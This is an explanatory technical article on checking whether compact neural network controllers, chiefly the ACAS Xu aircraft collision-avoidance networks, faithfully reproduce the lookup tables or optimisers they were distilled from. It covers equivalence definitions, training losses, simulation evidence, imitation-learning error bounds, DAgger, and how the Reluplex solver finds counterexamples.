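# Verifying that a distilled neural network controller matches its source policy

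## What is a distilled controller, and what would it mean for it to match its source?

A controller repeatedly reads the state of a physical system and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Good policies are often hard to run on small or slow hardware because they take the form of a table of several gigabytes, a large neural network, or an optimiser that has to solve a new problem at every step. Engineers can instead train a compact neural network to imitate the original policy. The compact network is called the distilled controller, or student, and the original is called the source policy.

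Training makes the student resemble its source on the training examples, but doesn't guarantee that the two will match on other inputs. A close copy of an unsafe policy is also unsafe. Anyone checking a student first has to decide what it should match and how closely.

Much of the published evidence concerns ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family of systems, and the US Federal Aviation Administration leads their development. The version for airliners is due to replace the collision avoidance system that large passenger aircraft carry now.

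### The ACAS Xu table

ACAS Xu looks at an encounter between the aircraft that carries it, the ownship, and one other aircraft, the intruder. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the encounter with seven variables:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
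| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
| v_own | speed of the ownship |
| v_int | speed of the intruder |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation |
| a_prev | the previous advisory |

An advisory is the action the system recommends, and there are five. "Clear of conflict" means no manoeuvre. "Weak left" and "weak right" mean a turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" mean a turn at 3 degrees per second.

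The controller chooses among them using a table that holds one score per advisory for each listed state, and it issues the advisory with the best score. The scores come from a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every combination of current state and action. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues explain the principle for the airliner version in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. A near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other, has a large negative value. Issuing an advisory has a small negative value because alerts disrupt the flight. Dynamic programming then computes the value of each action in each state, which is its immediate value plus the value of the best continuation from every possible next state, weighted by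 probability.

For ACAS Xu this gives hundreds of gigabytes of numbers. The designers shrank the table by a factor of 180 by dropping states in areas where the scores vary smoothly, leaving 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers in a little over 2 GB. Julian and colleagues call this smaller table the original. The source policy is therefore already an approximation, and a student that matched it perfectly would still not match the full solution.

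Modern computers can easily store two gigabytes, but the aim was to run on hardware that aircraft already carry, because certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. There is no formal memory limit for such hardware; Julian and colleagues judged that anything under 120 MB would be small enough.

### A continuous function in place of a grid

The students that most later work examines are the 45 networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe. Each one covers a single combination of previous advisory and τ, takes the other five variables as input, and returns five scores. Here the lowest score is best, so it is easier to think of the scores as costs. (Some papers on the table flip the sign and take the highest.)

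A layer of the network takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and replaces every negative result with zero. The last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Each ACAS Xu network has six such layers of 50 nodes, followed by a final round of weighted sums. Each network has 13,305 weights and constants, and all 45 networks together have about 599,000, which fit in less than 3 MB. The weights come from training on the table's grid points.

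A function of this kind is continuous and consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. The grid points do not determine what it does between them. Take a single input x with grid points at the whole numbers, and the function

10·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 20·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.6).

This function is zero at every whole number and rises to 1 at x = 0.5. Three nodes are enough to create a spike that a check of the grid cannot detect. Training is not meant to produce such spikes, but a low error on the grid does not rule them out. Katz and colleagues similarly point out that 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot prove that a continuous network has no faulty region.

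Continuity causes a second difficulty, because the scores in a table can jump. In ACAS Xu, "clear of conflict" receives an extra penalty if the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 ft of each other, so that the system does not end an alert too early. Julian and colleagues found that, far from the intruder, this penalty drops the score from about zero to −15 or lower at the edge of a band of states. A continuous network has to pass through the values in between, and they measured large errors around the band.

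### Three senses of "match"

Two policies are *epsilon-equivalent* on a region of inputs if their output scores differ by at most ε at every point in the region. They are *same-action equivalent*, also called top-1 equivalent, if they choose the same action at every point in the region. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) uses both definitions to compare a reference network with a compressed one.

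In the third sense, source and student match if both satisfy the same *specification*, with no direct comparison between them. A specification is a precise statement of what a controller must or must not do, written independently of the student. For example, it might require that the controller never return "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead. Someone has to write the specification, which *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes as a hard problem, at best partly solved. The paper presents equivalence as comparatively easy to formalise, because the old policy stands in for a description of correct behaviour.

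A small ε does not guarantee that the student chooses the same action as the source. If the source gives two advisories costs of 0.30 and 0.31, it chooses the first. A student that is within 0.02 of the source on each cost may output 0.315 and 0.300, and so choose the second.

Let c be the cost of the best action and g the gap between it and the second-best, so that every other action costs at least c + g. In the student, the best action costs at most c + ε and every other action costs at least c + g − ε, so the others are still worse by at least g − 2ε. **If the gap between the two best scores exceeds 2ε, the student keeps the action.** In the example, the gap is 0.01 and 2ε is 0.04, so the rule does not apply. The 2ε threshold cannot be lowered without knowing more about the student, because errors of ε in opposite directions reverse the order of two actions whose gap is smaller than 2ε.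 The student may still keep the action when the gap is small, but the bound on the scores cannot guarantee it.

This problem is common in ACAS Xu. Julian, Lopez and colleagues note in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the two best scores are close together in many states of the table. Their early student, a single large network, changed the best action in 2.07% of the grid states, the order of the best two in 23.83%, and some part of the five-action ranking in 37.94%. Fidelity (the share of inputs on which student and source agree) is therefore almost 98% if only the chosen action matters, but 62% if the whole ranking does.

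ACAS Xu needs more than the best action for each state. Its sensors are imperfect, so a filter supplies several possible states with weights, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest weighted average cost. Suppose there are two possible states with equal weight. The source gives advisories A and B costs of 0.30 and 0.31 in the first state, and 0.50 and 0.40 in the second. The averages are 0.40 for A and 0.355 for B, so the source picks B. Now suppose the student gives the same costs, except that it gives B 0.60 in the first state. It still prefers A in the first state and B in the second, as the source does, but its averages are 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B, so it picks A. Same-action equivalence on single states therefore doesn't guarantee the same advisory when the system has to average over several.

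Epsilon-equivalence still holds after this step. If every cost is within ε and the weights add up to one, every average is also within ε, and the gap rule applies to the averages. The deployed system may also add "online costs", which are fixed corrections to the scores, before it chooses an action. Epsilon-equivalence still holds then, because adding the same correction to the source's and the network's scores leaves the difference between them unchanged. In practice, when Julian and colleagues added online costs, the table's policy shifted towards more strong alerts and the network's shifted much less, because training had widened the gap between the network's best action and the rest.

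### The source needs a definition too

All these definitions cover every point in a region, but a table has values only at its grid points, and real encounters rarely fall on one. Until someone chooses an interpolation rule, there is no source policy between the grid points for the student to match.

The ACAS Xu table uses the nearest grid point. The airliner version blends the scores of the surrounding grid points by multilinear interpolation, as Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe. The choice can change the action. Let three advisories have these costs at two neighbouring grid points:

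| | at x = 0 | at x = 1 | halfway, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** |

With the nearest-point rule, the table recommends A in one half of the cell and B in the other, and never C. With linear interpolation, C is best from x = 0.4 to x = 0.6, although it is best at neither end of the cell. Jeannin and colleagues show the same effect in a two-dimensional cell. A student that returns C at the midpoint is right under linear interpolation and wrong under the nearest-point rule, and the table's numbers alone don't determine which rule is the correct reference.

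The nearest-point rule also sets a minimum for ε. Where the table's score jumps by J from one cell to the next, a continuous student has a single value at the border, which must differ from the score on one side by at least J/2. For the penalty of about 15 described above, ε is therefore at least about 7.5 for any continuous student of the raw table. In a later version, Julian and colleagues avoided this particular jump by removing the penalty from the training data and adding it back to the network's output. Disagreement near the borders is not necessarily harmful. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near mid-air collision that the table did not. Julian and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's smoother interpolation.

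### When the source itself breaks the specification

If the source and student take the same action everywhere, they satisfy and break the same rules about actions. If they differ, both may satisfy a given rule, both may break it, only the source may satisfy it, or only the student may. A *counterexample* is a concrete input or trajectory that violates the statement under test, and what it means depends on which of these four cases holds.

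| Source | Student | What a counterexample shows |
|---|---|---|
| meets the specification | meets it | The specification has none. A counterexample to equivalence marks a difference that the specification allows. |
| meets it | fails it | Compression introduced a fault. The input is also a disagreement. |
| fails it | meets it | The source has a fault that the student lacks. Forcing the two to agree would bring it back. |
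| fails it | fails it | The student may have inherited the fault or added its own. Running the source on the same input tells which. |

Two sets of checks, nine years apart, provide real examples of some of these. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks and tested each on some or all of the 45 networks. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, tested the same ten properties on ACAS Xu tables, using an exact re-encoding of the advisories. The comparison is rough because the 2026 study used five tables of about 90 million states each, while the networks learned from a different table of 120 million states.

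Properties 3 and 4 require that, under certain conditions, the system never return "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. They hold for all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested and for all five tables. A network and its table may still differ over which way to turn without violating either property. Compression can also introduce a violation, as it did with Property 8, which requires the system to either continue "weak left" or return "clear of conflict" when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". The lookup table for that previous advisory satisfies the property, but the solver found an input on which the network violates it and disagrees with the table.

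It is harder to document a faulty source with a sound student. Boniol and colleagues report that several properties proved for networks fail on the tables. Property 5 may be an example. It holds for the one network that Katz and colleagues tested and fails on two of the five tables, but each table belongs to a different previous advisory, so the failing tables may not include that network's source. Property 1 is no better as evidence, because it limits a score and the re-encoded tables store no scores. The simulated encounter with the earlier alert is a clearer example, if the specification is only that this encounter must not end in a near mid-air collision.

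A source policy can itself fail. Jeannin and colleagues compared the airliner table with a mathematical model of safe advisories at 648.6 billion grid points. The table's advisory was unsafe under the model at 2.3% of them, about 15 billion, even though a safer one was available. The model is strict because it assumes that both aircraft fly straight courses apart from the ownship's climbs and descents, and that no later advisory corrects the first. Many of those cases would therefore turn out safe in flight. But one counterexample revealed inaccurate timing estimates in the table, which the developers began improving.

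Specifications can be wrong as well. Under property 2, "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring action for a distant and much slower intruder. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 networks. The networks lean towards repeating the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, and this behaviour was later judged acceptable. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the ground truth of the system should be the tables or the operational specification. On this evidence, neither is enough alone, because the timing fault was a reason to change the table and property 2 was a reason to change the specification. A counterexample is therefore a reason to check the student, the source and the rule.

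### What a verifier can settle

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a statement about it and looks for a proof or a counterexample. It is *sound* if it never certifies a false statement and *complete* if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time.

A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the 300 nodes of one ACAS Xu network allow up to 2^300 combinations, and within each combination the network is a linear function. Good algorithms skip most of these combinations, but not always enough to finish in the time available. Katz and colleagues ran out of time on four of the 45 networks for property 1 and got no verdict on property 7. There is a theoretical reason to expect such failures. Teuber and colleagues' 2021 paper proves that deciding epsilon-equivalence of two ReLU networks is coNP-complete, and the 2024 paper by Teuber and colleagues proves the same for same-action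 equivalence. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case.

A method that is sound in theory can also lose that soundness when implemented in software. The method of Katz and colleagues extends the simplex algorithm, which is sound and complete, but their program calculates with rounded numbers, and they say that it does not guarantee soundness. This affects proofs more than counterexamples, because anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the source and student on it, while trusting a proof requires trusting the program that produced it.

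Many verifiers save time with an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every possible behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. If the whole set satisfies the statement, the statement is proved. If it does not, the violation may come only from impossible behaviours, and the verifier has to refine its bounds or return "unknown". Such a method is sound, but without refinement it is incomplete. Comparing two networks needs special care because bounding their outputs separately discards the fact that both received the same input. Suppose two networks both return their input x unchanged, and x lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that bounds each output separately finds that both lie between 0 and 1, so it bounds their difference between −1 and 1, although the true difference is always zero.

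Apart from the simulated encounters, everything so far concerns a single decision. Such checks are *open-loop*. A *closed-loop* check follows the network and the aircraft together over time to answer the question people care about. For the ACAS Xu networks, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) frames this question as whether there is any starting position of the two aircraft from which the system allows a near mid-air collision.

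The two kinds of check can produce different results. Julian (2020), in *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks*, points out that an unsafe action in some state does no harm if the network's earlier actions keep the aircraft out of that state. An open-loop counterexample may therefore describe a situation that never arises. But disagreements can also grow, because the previous advisory is one of the seven inputs and ACAS Xu issues a new one every second. If the source returns "weak left" and the student "clear of conflict", one second later the two controllers receive different inputs and their aircraft have begun to follow different paths.

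## How is a table compressed into a network, and what can testing show about the result?

Compressing the ACAS Xu table means training a neural network by adjusting its weights until it returns roughly the right five scores for each of the table's 120 million states. The aircraft then only has to store the weights. Julian and colleagues first did this in 2016, with a single network for the whole table.

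Functions simpler than a neural network fit the table badly. In a follow-up published in 2019, Julian and colleagues tried a linear function. Its typical error was 17.9, about the standard deviation of the scores, so returning the average score every time would have done almost as well. They also tried decision trees, which sort states into groups by threshold tests and store an average score for each group. With trees of up to 100 MB, the chosen action still differed from the table's in more than 6% of states.

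### Training the network

The 2016 network takes the seven variables of an encounter as input, passes them through six hidden layers and returns five costs. It has about 600,000 weights and constants, compared with 600 million numbers in the table, so it takes up a thousandth of the memory, or 2.4 MB. Julian and colleagues aimed for that size and compared networks with three to seven hidden layers. A seventh layer brought little improvement. Training went through the whole table 1,200 times and took four days on four graphics processors.

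Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss function, a formula that combines the network's errors into one number. The usual choice is the mean squared error, which works well for matching the table's scores, but the network can still rank two advisories in the wrong order when their scores are close. Suppose the table scores two advisories 0.30 and 0.31, where lower is better. One network returns 0.29 and 0.32, and another returns 0.31 and 0.30. Both are off by 0.01 on each score, so they have the same mean squared error, but the second network picks the wrong advisory.

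Julian and colleagues therefore made the loss *asymmetric*. It penalises an error more heavily if the error makes the best action look worse or another action look better. The loss multiplies the square of such an error by k for the other actions and by 4k for the best action, because each state has four other actions and one best action. In the example, the first network's errors are both harmless, so its loss is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. The second network's loss is 4k × 0.01² + k × 0.01² = 0.0005k. Since k is greater than 1, the second network's loss is now more than 2.5 times the first's, and training moves away from it.

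Another option was cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, but it rewards the right choice of action and ignores the scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores too, because it averages them over several possible states.

With the plain squared error, the network kept the table's turning advisories in only 72 to 74% of the states where the table issued them. With the asymmetric loss, it kept 90 to 94%. Fidelity over the whole grid is higher, at almost 98%, because it also counts the states where the table advises "clear of conflict", which the network reproduces more often. Since at least 6% of turning advisories change but only 2.07% of all advisories do, turning advisories can fill at most about a third of the grid. A network that always returned "clear of conflict" would therefore agree with the table in at least about two thirds of the states, yet would never prevent a collision. A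 fidelity figure is hard to interpret without the distribution of states it was measured on and a breakdown by action.

### The student that outscored its source

Julian and colleagues then ran the table and the network through more than 1.5 million simulated encounters, with varied geometry and sensor noise. The encounters came from a statistical model of the airspace, and each was weighted by its likelihood.

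| Probability per encounter | Table | Network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 0.0001546 | 0.0001272 | −18% |
| Any alert | 0.55485 | 0.53128 | −4% |
| Reversal of a turn advisory | 0.007438 | 0.006903 | −7% |

The network did better than the table on all three measures. It can do so because the table is itself an approximation, and the network's smoother interpolation sometimes leads it to alert earlier. Many disagreements with the table are also harmless. A table-folding method in the same study changed the best action in 11.61% of states at its coarsest setting, yet its collision rate was within 1% of the table's.

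The 18% reduction in collisions is uncertain, and the study gives no confidence intervals. If all encounters had equal weight, the rates would correspond to about 232 collisions for the table and 191 for the network. If the two sets of runs were also independent, that difference would be about two standard errors, which is only suggestive evidence of a real reduction. The encounters also concentrate on near misses. Julian and colleagues say the reduction in alerts may not hold in a broader sample, because alerting earlier often means more unnecessary alerts.

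A lower total can also hide new failures. The total would be the same whether the network avoided 41 of the table's collisions and caused none of its own, or avoided 141 and caused 100 new ones. To tell these cases apart, testers have to run both controllers through the same encounters and count the collisions unique to each. The published totals don't include those counts.

A recent case from power electronics has this problem. Sheng, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC*, trained a network to imitate an optimiser that switches a voltage converter between four modes. The network picks the same mode as the optimiser in 92% of test states. Under normal operating conditions, its average cost by the optimiser's formula was half the optimiser's. But its output voltage overshot the 180 V target by 33.39 V, against 8.93 V for the optimiser.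 The cost formula leaves out the output voltage, so the overshoot could not show up in the cost. The mean squared error of the output voltage was also lower for the network than for the optimiser, at 6.22 against 14.13, because a short spike adds little to an average. The exact size of the spike is uncertain, since a separate comparison in the same paper lists an overshoot of only 7.08 V for a network trained the same way.

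### Splitting the network into 45

In the 2019 study, the single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. ACAS Xu has one second between advisories, and in that time it may have to evaluate several possible states for each of up to 30 intruders. Julian and colleagues first tried deleting the weakest connections, but deleting 60% of them doubled the error and would still have saved too little time.

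They then split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and τ, so only one has to run for each state. Each network has six layers of 45 nodes, slightly fewer than the 50 per layer in the networks that Katz and colleagues examined. Together the 45 networks are about as large as the single one and take 3% less time than the table.

By then the table itself had changed. The old one too often returned "clear of conflict" in the middle of an encounter and then had to alert again, a fault known as a split advisory. Julian and colleagues compared the updated table with three versions of the 45 networks over 10 million encounters:

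| | Near mid-air collision | Alert | Reversal | Split advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 0.0001472 | 0.6705 | 0.0270 | 0.0969 |
| First version | 0.0001846 | 0.5668 | 0.0475 | 0.0701 |
| "Clear of conflict" penalty removed from training | 0.0001564 | 0.6098 | 0.0435 | 0.0754 |
| Online costs also used in training | 0.0001451 | 0.6513 | 0.0314 | 0.0801 |

The first version of the networks had 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table. Most of the excess disappeared once the networks no longer had to reproduce the abrupt "clear of conflict" penalty. Plots of the table's and the networks' advisories then matched well, but the networks still reversed their turns 61% more often. This happened because the asymmetric loss had widened the gap between the best action and the rest, so the online costs changed the networks' choices too rarely. Julian and colleagues solved most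 of this by redefining the "best" action in the loss as the best one after the online costs are applied.

Simulation tested the whole system and exposed a fault that comparing the raw policies had missed. It is less convincing as evidence that the final network is safer than the table. If all runs were weighted equally, the rates would correspond to 1,451 collisions for the final network and 1,472 for the table, a difference well within chance if the runs were independent. The first network's 374 extra collisions were too many to attribute to chance. Reversals are still 16% more common with the final network than with the table.

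### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a test finds no failures at all. Let p be the true share of encounters in which the controller fails, and let N be the number of independent encounters in the test. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^N. If p is large, a clean run is very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against large values of p. The value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance satisfies

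(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/N. This is the *rule of three*: if N independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence.

A run of 1.5 million encounters without a failure would therefore put the failure rate below one in 500,000. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take three billion such encounters. The ACAS Xu simulations did contain near mid-air collisions, so the rule doesn't apply to those and can only bound the rate of some other specific fault that never appeared.

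The trials have to be independent. Decisions made in successive seconds of one encounter are not, so N is the number of encounters, not decisions. If developers find a failure and retrain the network, they can't count a rerun of the same encounters as new evidence, because they used those encounters to change the network.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that the test sampled. One of the small networks might give a bad advisory only in a region that spans 1% of the range of each of its five inputs. That region fills 0.01⁵ of the input space, or one part in ten billion, so ten million states drawn uniformly at random have a 0.1% chance of hitting it. But if a common type of encounter passes through the region, aircraft will regularly receive the bad advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, searched backwards from collisions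 instead of sampling encounters at random.

### Small errors that compound

Once a student departs from its source, it may reach states that the source never visits and that the student's training may not have covered. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much worse the student can perform as a result.

Let a task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the share of states on which student and source disagree, measured along the source's own trajectories. Until their first disagreement, the two go through the same states, so the chance that they part at some point is at most T × ε. After that, every remaining step could go wrong, at a total cost of at most T. The student's expected extra cost is therefore at most

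T × ε × T = T²ε.

A 60-second encounter has 60 decisions. If ε is 2%, the bound is 72, which is more than the maximum cost of 60. So 98% fidelity on the source's states does not guarantee anything about the encounter as a whole.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example of such losses in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training, the model always receives the correct previous item. In use, it receives its own last prediction, so one mistake can spoil the items that follow. For an error rate of 2% and 60 items, the formula they quote gives about 19 expected mistakes, compared with 1.2 if mistakes didn't carry over.

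The bound is lower if the source can recover from the student's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the source takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most u × T × ε. With u = 3, the bound for the 60-second encounter is 3.6 instead of 72. In collision avoidance, u is likely to be small while there is time to correct a wrong turn, and large in the last seconds before a collision. For this bound to hold, ε must now be the disagreement rate on the states that the *student* visits. Testers can measure it by running the student and checking what the source would have done at every step.

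Without that step, a test can miss serious disagreements. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) derives a similar bound for tasks with no fixed end and notes that disagreements on states the source rarely visits barely affect it. ACAS Xu has less of this problem than most cases because its students train on every grid state, including those the table's advisories would normally avoid. A student that learns from recordings of its source has no data on the states its source avoids.

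All of this applies to a choice between separate actions, such as five advisories. Continuous actions, such as a steering angle, can be much harder to imitate. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a student's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the physical system is stable, so that the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves. Their result concerns students that respond smoothly to the state and learn only from recordings, without knowing how the system reacts to their actions, and it doesn't apply if the recordings cover a wide enough spread of states.

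### Training on the student's own mistakes

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Run the source, record the states it visits and its actions, and train a student on them.
2. Run the student and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the source for the right action in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Retrain the student on all the data and go back to step 2. At the end, keep the version that does best in validation.

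"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on the video game Super Mario Bros., with a planning algorithm as the source policy. A student that learned only from the planner's runs often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its runs contained no examples of how to get free. Recording more runs didn't help. DAgger added the positions where the student got stuck to the training data, along with the planner's way out, and the student learned to free itself.

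DAgger also guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T, at least one student has an extra cost of at most about u × T × ε, where ε is the lowest error any single student of that type could reach on all the states collected. If the network is too small to imitate the source well, ε stays high and DAgger can't fix that. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning one with a single minimum and no flat stretches. Deep networks don't satisfy this assumption, so the evidence that DAgger works for them comes from experiments.

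Samuel and Verma (2026), in *Coupled State-Space Modelling, Control, and Policy Distillation for Hybrid Rigid-Pneumatic Manipulators*, provide a good one. They simulated a robot arm that combines motors with air-driven bellows. The source is an optimiser that plans ahead with a model of the arm, but it is too slow for the arm's control step of 5 milliseconds, so they trained a network to imitate it. A run succeeds if the tip of the arm comes within 10 mm of its goal and stays there for 20 steps. For an arm with two segments, the student performed as follows:

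| Student's training | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of the optimiser only | 55.4% | 16.0% |
| One round of DAgger | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Two rounds of DAgger | 93.7% | 0.0% |

The first student's typical error was only 0.09 on recorded states held out of training, for actions that range from −1 to 1. But it collided in 16% of runs, while the optimiser never did. Samuel and Verma explain that the recordings contained no states close to a collision, so the student had not learned how to avoid one. After two rounds of DAgger, it had no collisions in 1,000 runs, which by the rule of three puts its collision rate below about 0.3%.

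On identical goals, the optimiser succeeded 95.0% of the time and the final student 92.4%. The optimiser succeeded in only 91.4% of its own recorded attempts, but those had different goals, so that figure should not be compared with the student's.

On a longer arm with three segments, a larger network and one more round of DAgger raised the success rate from about 64% to 78.8%, but the average error on held-out data fell only from 0.0602 to 0.0596. Someone choosing between the two networks by that error would have had little reason to prefer the better one. When Samuel and Verma added a 0.10 kg load to the arm, the final student's success rate fell to 42.4%, while the optimiser still reached every goal.

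The gap between offline and closed-loop results can be even wider. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) cut a robot control network from 12 layers to 8 and retrained it to imitate the original. On recorded data, the smaller network predicted the gripper's action with 99.6% of the original's accuracy and matched the original on the direction of movement. Jia then tested both networks in simulation on putting an object into a basket. The original succeeded in 40 of 72 attempts and the smaller network in none. In a subset of 24 attempts, the smaller network moved the object 18 times and grasped it 11 times, but never got it to the basket.

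Further training on the original data didn't help, but replacing half of that data with 324 successful runs of the original network in the test environment did. The student then succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts on layouts it had not trained on, compared with 17 for the original network. This remedy differs from DAgger because the new data came from states that the original network visited, not the student. The new runs also differed from the old data in several ways: they took place in the simulator, they were all successful, and the original network had chosen every action. Jia's experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences, and it covers a single task.

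## How does a solver find an input on which the network departs from the table?

A solver searches a whole region of inputs at once, whereas a test evaluates the network only at inputs that someone chose or drew at random. Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks in 2017.

The solver needs the question as a list of equations and inequalities. Take the rule that the network must return "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The list has three parts:

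1. **Limits on the inputs**, such as a distance between 250 and 400 ft. They mark out the region where the rule applies.
2. **The network.** Each weighted sum is a linear equation. Each ReLU, with input x and output y, is one of two linear cases: either x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x ≤ 0 and y = 0.
3. **The opposite of the rule.** Some other advisory has a cost no higher than that of "strong right". There are four other advisories, so this means four searches.

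Any numbers that satisfy the whole list are a counterexample. If no numbers do, the rule holds at every point of the region, including those between the table's grid points.

Without the ReLUs, this would be a routine problem for the simplex algorithm, the standard method for systems of linear inequalities. Picking a case for every ReLU also makes it routine, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Katz and colleagues tried five general-purpose solvers on eight easy questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours. Two solvers answered none, and two answered two each. The fifth, a commercial optimiser called Gurobi, answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the rest. According to its logs, those three were the only ones on which it could avoid picking cases. Reluplex answered all eight questions, in 2 to 93 seconds.

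### A search worked by hand

Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables that may temporarily be inconsistent. It first finds values that satisfy the linear equations and bounds, then repairs the inconsistent ReLUs one at a time. It considers the active and inactive cases separately only for ReLUs that keep becoming inconsistent after repair.

Take again the three-node function

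f(x) = 10·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 20·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.6),

whose spike a check at the whole numbers misses. Let the rule be that the output stays below 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1. The solver then looks for an x in that range with an output of at least 0.5. Write a, b and c for the inputs of the three ReLUs and A, B and C for their outputs, so that the network's output is 10A − 20B + 10C. A simplified version of the search goes like this:

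1. Start at x = 0. Then a = −0.4, b = −0.5 and c = −0.6, while A, B, C and the output are all 0. The only thing wrong is that the output is below 0.5.
2. Raise A to 0.05, which lifts the output to 0.5. This breaks the first ReLU, because a is still −0.4 and A should therefore be 0.
3. Repair that ReLU by raising a to 0.05. Since a = x − 0.4, x becomes 0.45. This makes b = −0.05 and c = −0.15, so B and C are still correct at 0.

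Everything on the list now holds, so x = 0.45 is a counterexample. The solver found it after two corrections, without having to pick a case. Katz and colleagues work through a two-node example that is also solved without picking a case.

Proving a rule takes more work. Suppose the rule is that the output stays below 1.5, which is true because the spike is only 1 high. No series of corrections can succeed, so some ReLU will keep breaking. After five repairs to the same ReLU, Reluplex splits the problem in two and solves it once for each case of that ReLU. If it splits on the second ReLU, the two halves are:

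- **x ≤ 0.5.** Here B = 0. Since c is at most −0.1, C is 0 as well. A is at most 0.1, so the output is at most 1.
- **x ≥ 0.5.** Here A = x − 0.4 and B = x − 0.5, so the output is 6 − 10x + 10C. C can be anything from 0 to 0.4 as far as its limits go, which would allow an output of 5, so the solver has to split again. If x ≤ 0.6, then C = 0 and the output is 6 − 10x, which is at most 1. If x ≥ 0.6, then C = x − 0.6 and the output is exactly 0.

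The solver needed only three cases to cover all 2³ = 8 combinations, because fixing one ReLU narrowed the limits on the others. The reduction is much larger in the ACAS Xu networks, where Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others.

### Ten rules for ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked each on the networks to which it applied:

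| | Rule | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | holds on 41, no verdict on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | holds on 1, fails on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder close, straight ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 8 hours |
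| 4 | Intruder close, straight ahead and flying away more slowly than the ownship: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | no verdict | |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | fails | 11 hours |
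| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | holds | 28 hours |
| 10 | Faraway intruder after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 5.5 hours |

Property 8 applies to the network used when the previous advisory was "weak left" and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 100 seconds. The intruder is behind the ownship and to its right, at any distance up to 60,760 ft. The two aircraft fly in nearly the same direction, each at 600 to 1,200 ft per second. With so much time left, the network should either keep advising "weak left" or end the alert. The solver therefore looked for an input at which "weak right", "strong left" or "strong right" has a lower cost than both permitted advisories.

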